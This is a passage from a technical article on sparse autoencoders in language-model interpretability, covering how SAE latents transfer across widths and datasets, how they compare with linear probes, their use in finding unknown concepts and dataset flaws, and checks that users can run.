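The larger limitation is that knockoffs test whether a latent helps predict a label, not whether the network uses it. Sentiment can partly be predicted from many random projections of an activation, so latents with random encoder directions could also pass. The method addresses chance correlations, which arise with any large dictionary whether or not the activations are linear.

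### Moving to another SAE or to new data

The low agreement between training runs suggests that many findings about single latents will not carry over to another SAE. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about changes in dictionary size and training data. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ atoms, with nonnegative coefficients, and that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of RIP. They prove that an SAE too small to hold every atom should approximately recover the most common ones if it allows the right number of active latents and its loss is near the minimum. Larger SAEs should then keep the atoms that smaller ones find, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms common in both.

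The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% had a match in every larger SAE. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. With principal component analysis, most pairs shared no directions and none shared more than 15%.

The theory also predicts that if a general latent disappears as the SAE grows, it will return once the SAE is large enough to hold both the general concept and the specific ones. The researchers found cases of this among features for geography, species and word prefixes.

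These results are good evidence that a common latent often reappears when the SAE's width changes. They are weaker evidence that it is a true atom, because SAEs of every width have the same kind of loss function and can make the same errors as a result. Even between the two most similar collections, about 40% of latents had no match, so a finding about one latent can easily depend on the training text.

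The concept detector must also keep working on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight tasks on altered data, including translations and cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and the SAE probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression did. The researchers suspected that the probes relied on irrelevant latents, so they asked a language model to rank the latents by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. This improved accuracy on some tasks, but by far less than the altered data had reduced it. The reason may be that relevant latents can also fail, as the living-room latent did.

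*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found that SAEs did persistently worse on data unlike their training data. Keeping the dictionary but replacing the encoder with a separate search for each input closed part of the gap, so the encoder causes some of the failure.

### Looking for concepts nobody has named

In most of these comparisons, the researcher already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples of it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that SAEs are most useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept matters. A linear probe can detect whether a headline expresses surprise, but the researcher must already have thought of surprise as a possible reason people click. An SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can check which of them predict clicks.

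They also argue that we should expect SAEs to do worse on known concepts, because a reconstruction has less information than the activation. This explains why an SAE can't beat the best possible probe. But a real probe learns from limited data and could have benefited from a simpler input, as both Smith's and Kantamneni's teams had hoped.

For discovery, it doesn't matter much whether the latents are the network's true features. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, they can label surprise in new headlines without the SAE and test the idea. They can test a hypothesis about the network by intervention, as Anthropic's researchers did with the curve for character counts.

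Smith and colleagues found a similar use by accident. One of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, and doing so probably helped the linear probes too.

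Kantamneni and colleagues found a comparable flaw in a collection of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They could also find it without an SAE, by looking at the tokens on which a logistic regression classifier responded most strongly, although SAEs make this kind of inspection convenient.

An SAE is much less reliable for showing that a model has no problems than for finding them. Suspicious latents may lead to a real problem, but if none turn up, the SAE may have missed one.

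After these results, DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour and debugging data. They recommended linear probes as a low-compute way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour. They did not rule out returning to SAE research, and cited Matryoshka SAEs as a sign that some known faults can be fixed.

### Checks that a user can run

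Each of the following checks supports a limited claim, so the choice depends on what the user wants to conclude.

| Check | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Retrain with other seeds and widths | The latent doesn't depend on one random start or dictionary size |
| Compare with a linear probe | The SAE adds something on this task |
| Compare with a partly random SAE | The score comes from what the SAE learned, not from the number of latents |
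| Measure approximate RIP | Similar activations can't have very different codes, among the supports tested |
| Intervene on the latent | The network's output depends on this direction |

A user comparing seeds should look for the particular latent behind the finding, because the average match over the dictionary can be high even when that latent is missing from the other runs. Both its encoder direction and its atom should have a match in those runs. The runs must also start from different random values, since Korznikov and colleagues found that most atoms in one SAE were still close to their starting directions after 5% of training, when the loss had nearly levelled off.

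The linear probe needs the same labels and access to the same tokens as the SAE probe. Both need testing on data that differ from the training data in language and style, and across the concept's whole range, which in the age example includes children and the elderly.

The random comparison needs to repeat the whole search with random encoder directions, choosing the best latent from the same number of candidates. The final score needs to come from new examples. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, an unrelated latent's AUC typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.06, so the best of 73,728 such latents would reach roughly 0.75 on those examples by luck.

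Approximate RIP is easier to refute than to confirm, because a single pair of activations can show that it fails. The $\delta$ for a pair can be computed from the singular values of the matrix of atoms active on either activation. A small $\delta$ limits ambiguity in the codes only if the residual is also small, and it doesn't show that the network itself uses those atoms.

An intervention on a latent needs a control, such as a change of the same length in a random direction, and a measurement of concepts that should stay the same. To test a claim that a latent changes only one concept, the user should repeat the intervention with other concepts present and absent, because additivity may fail only in some combinations. The test should use inputs where the concept is present, whether or not the latent fires, so that it includes the cases the latent misses.
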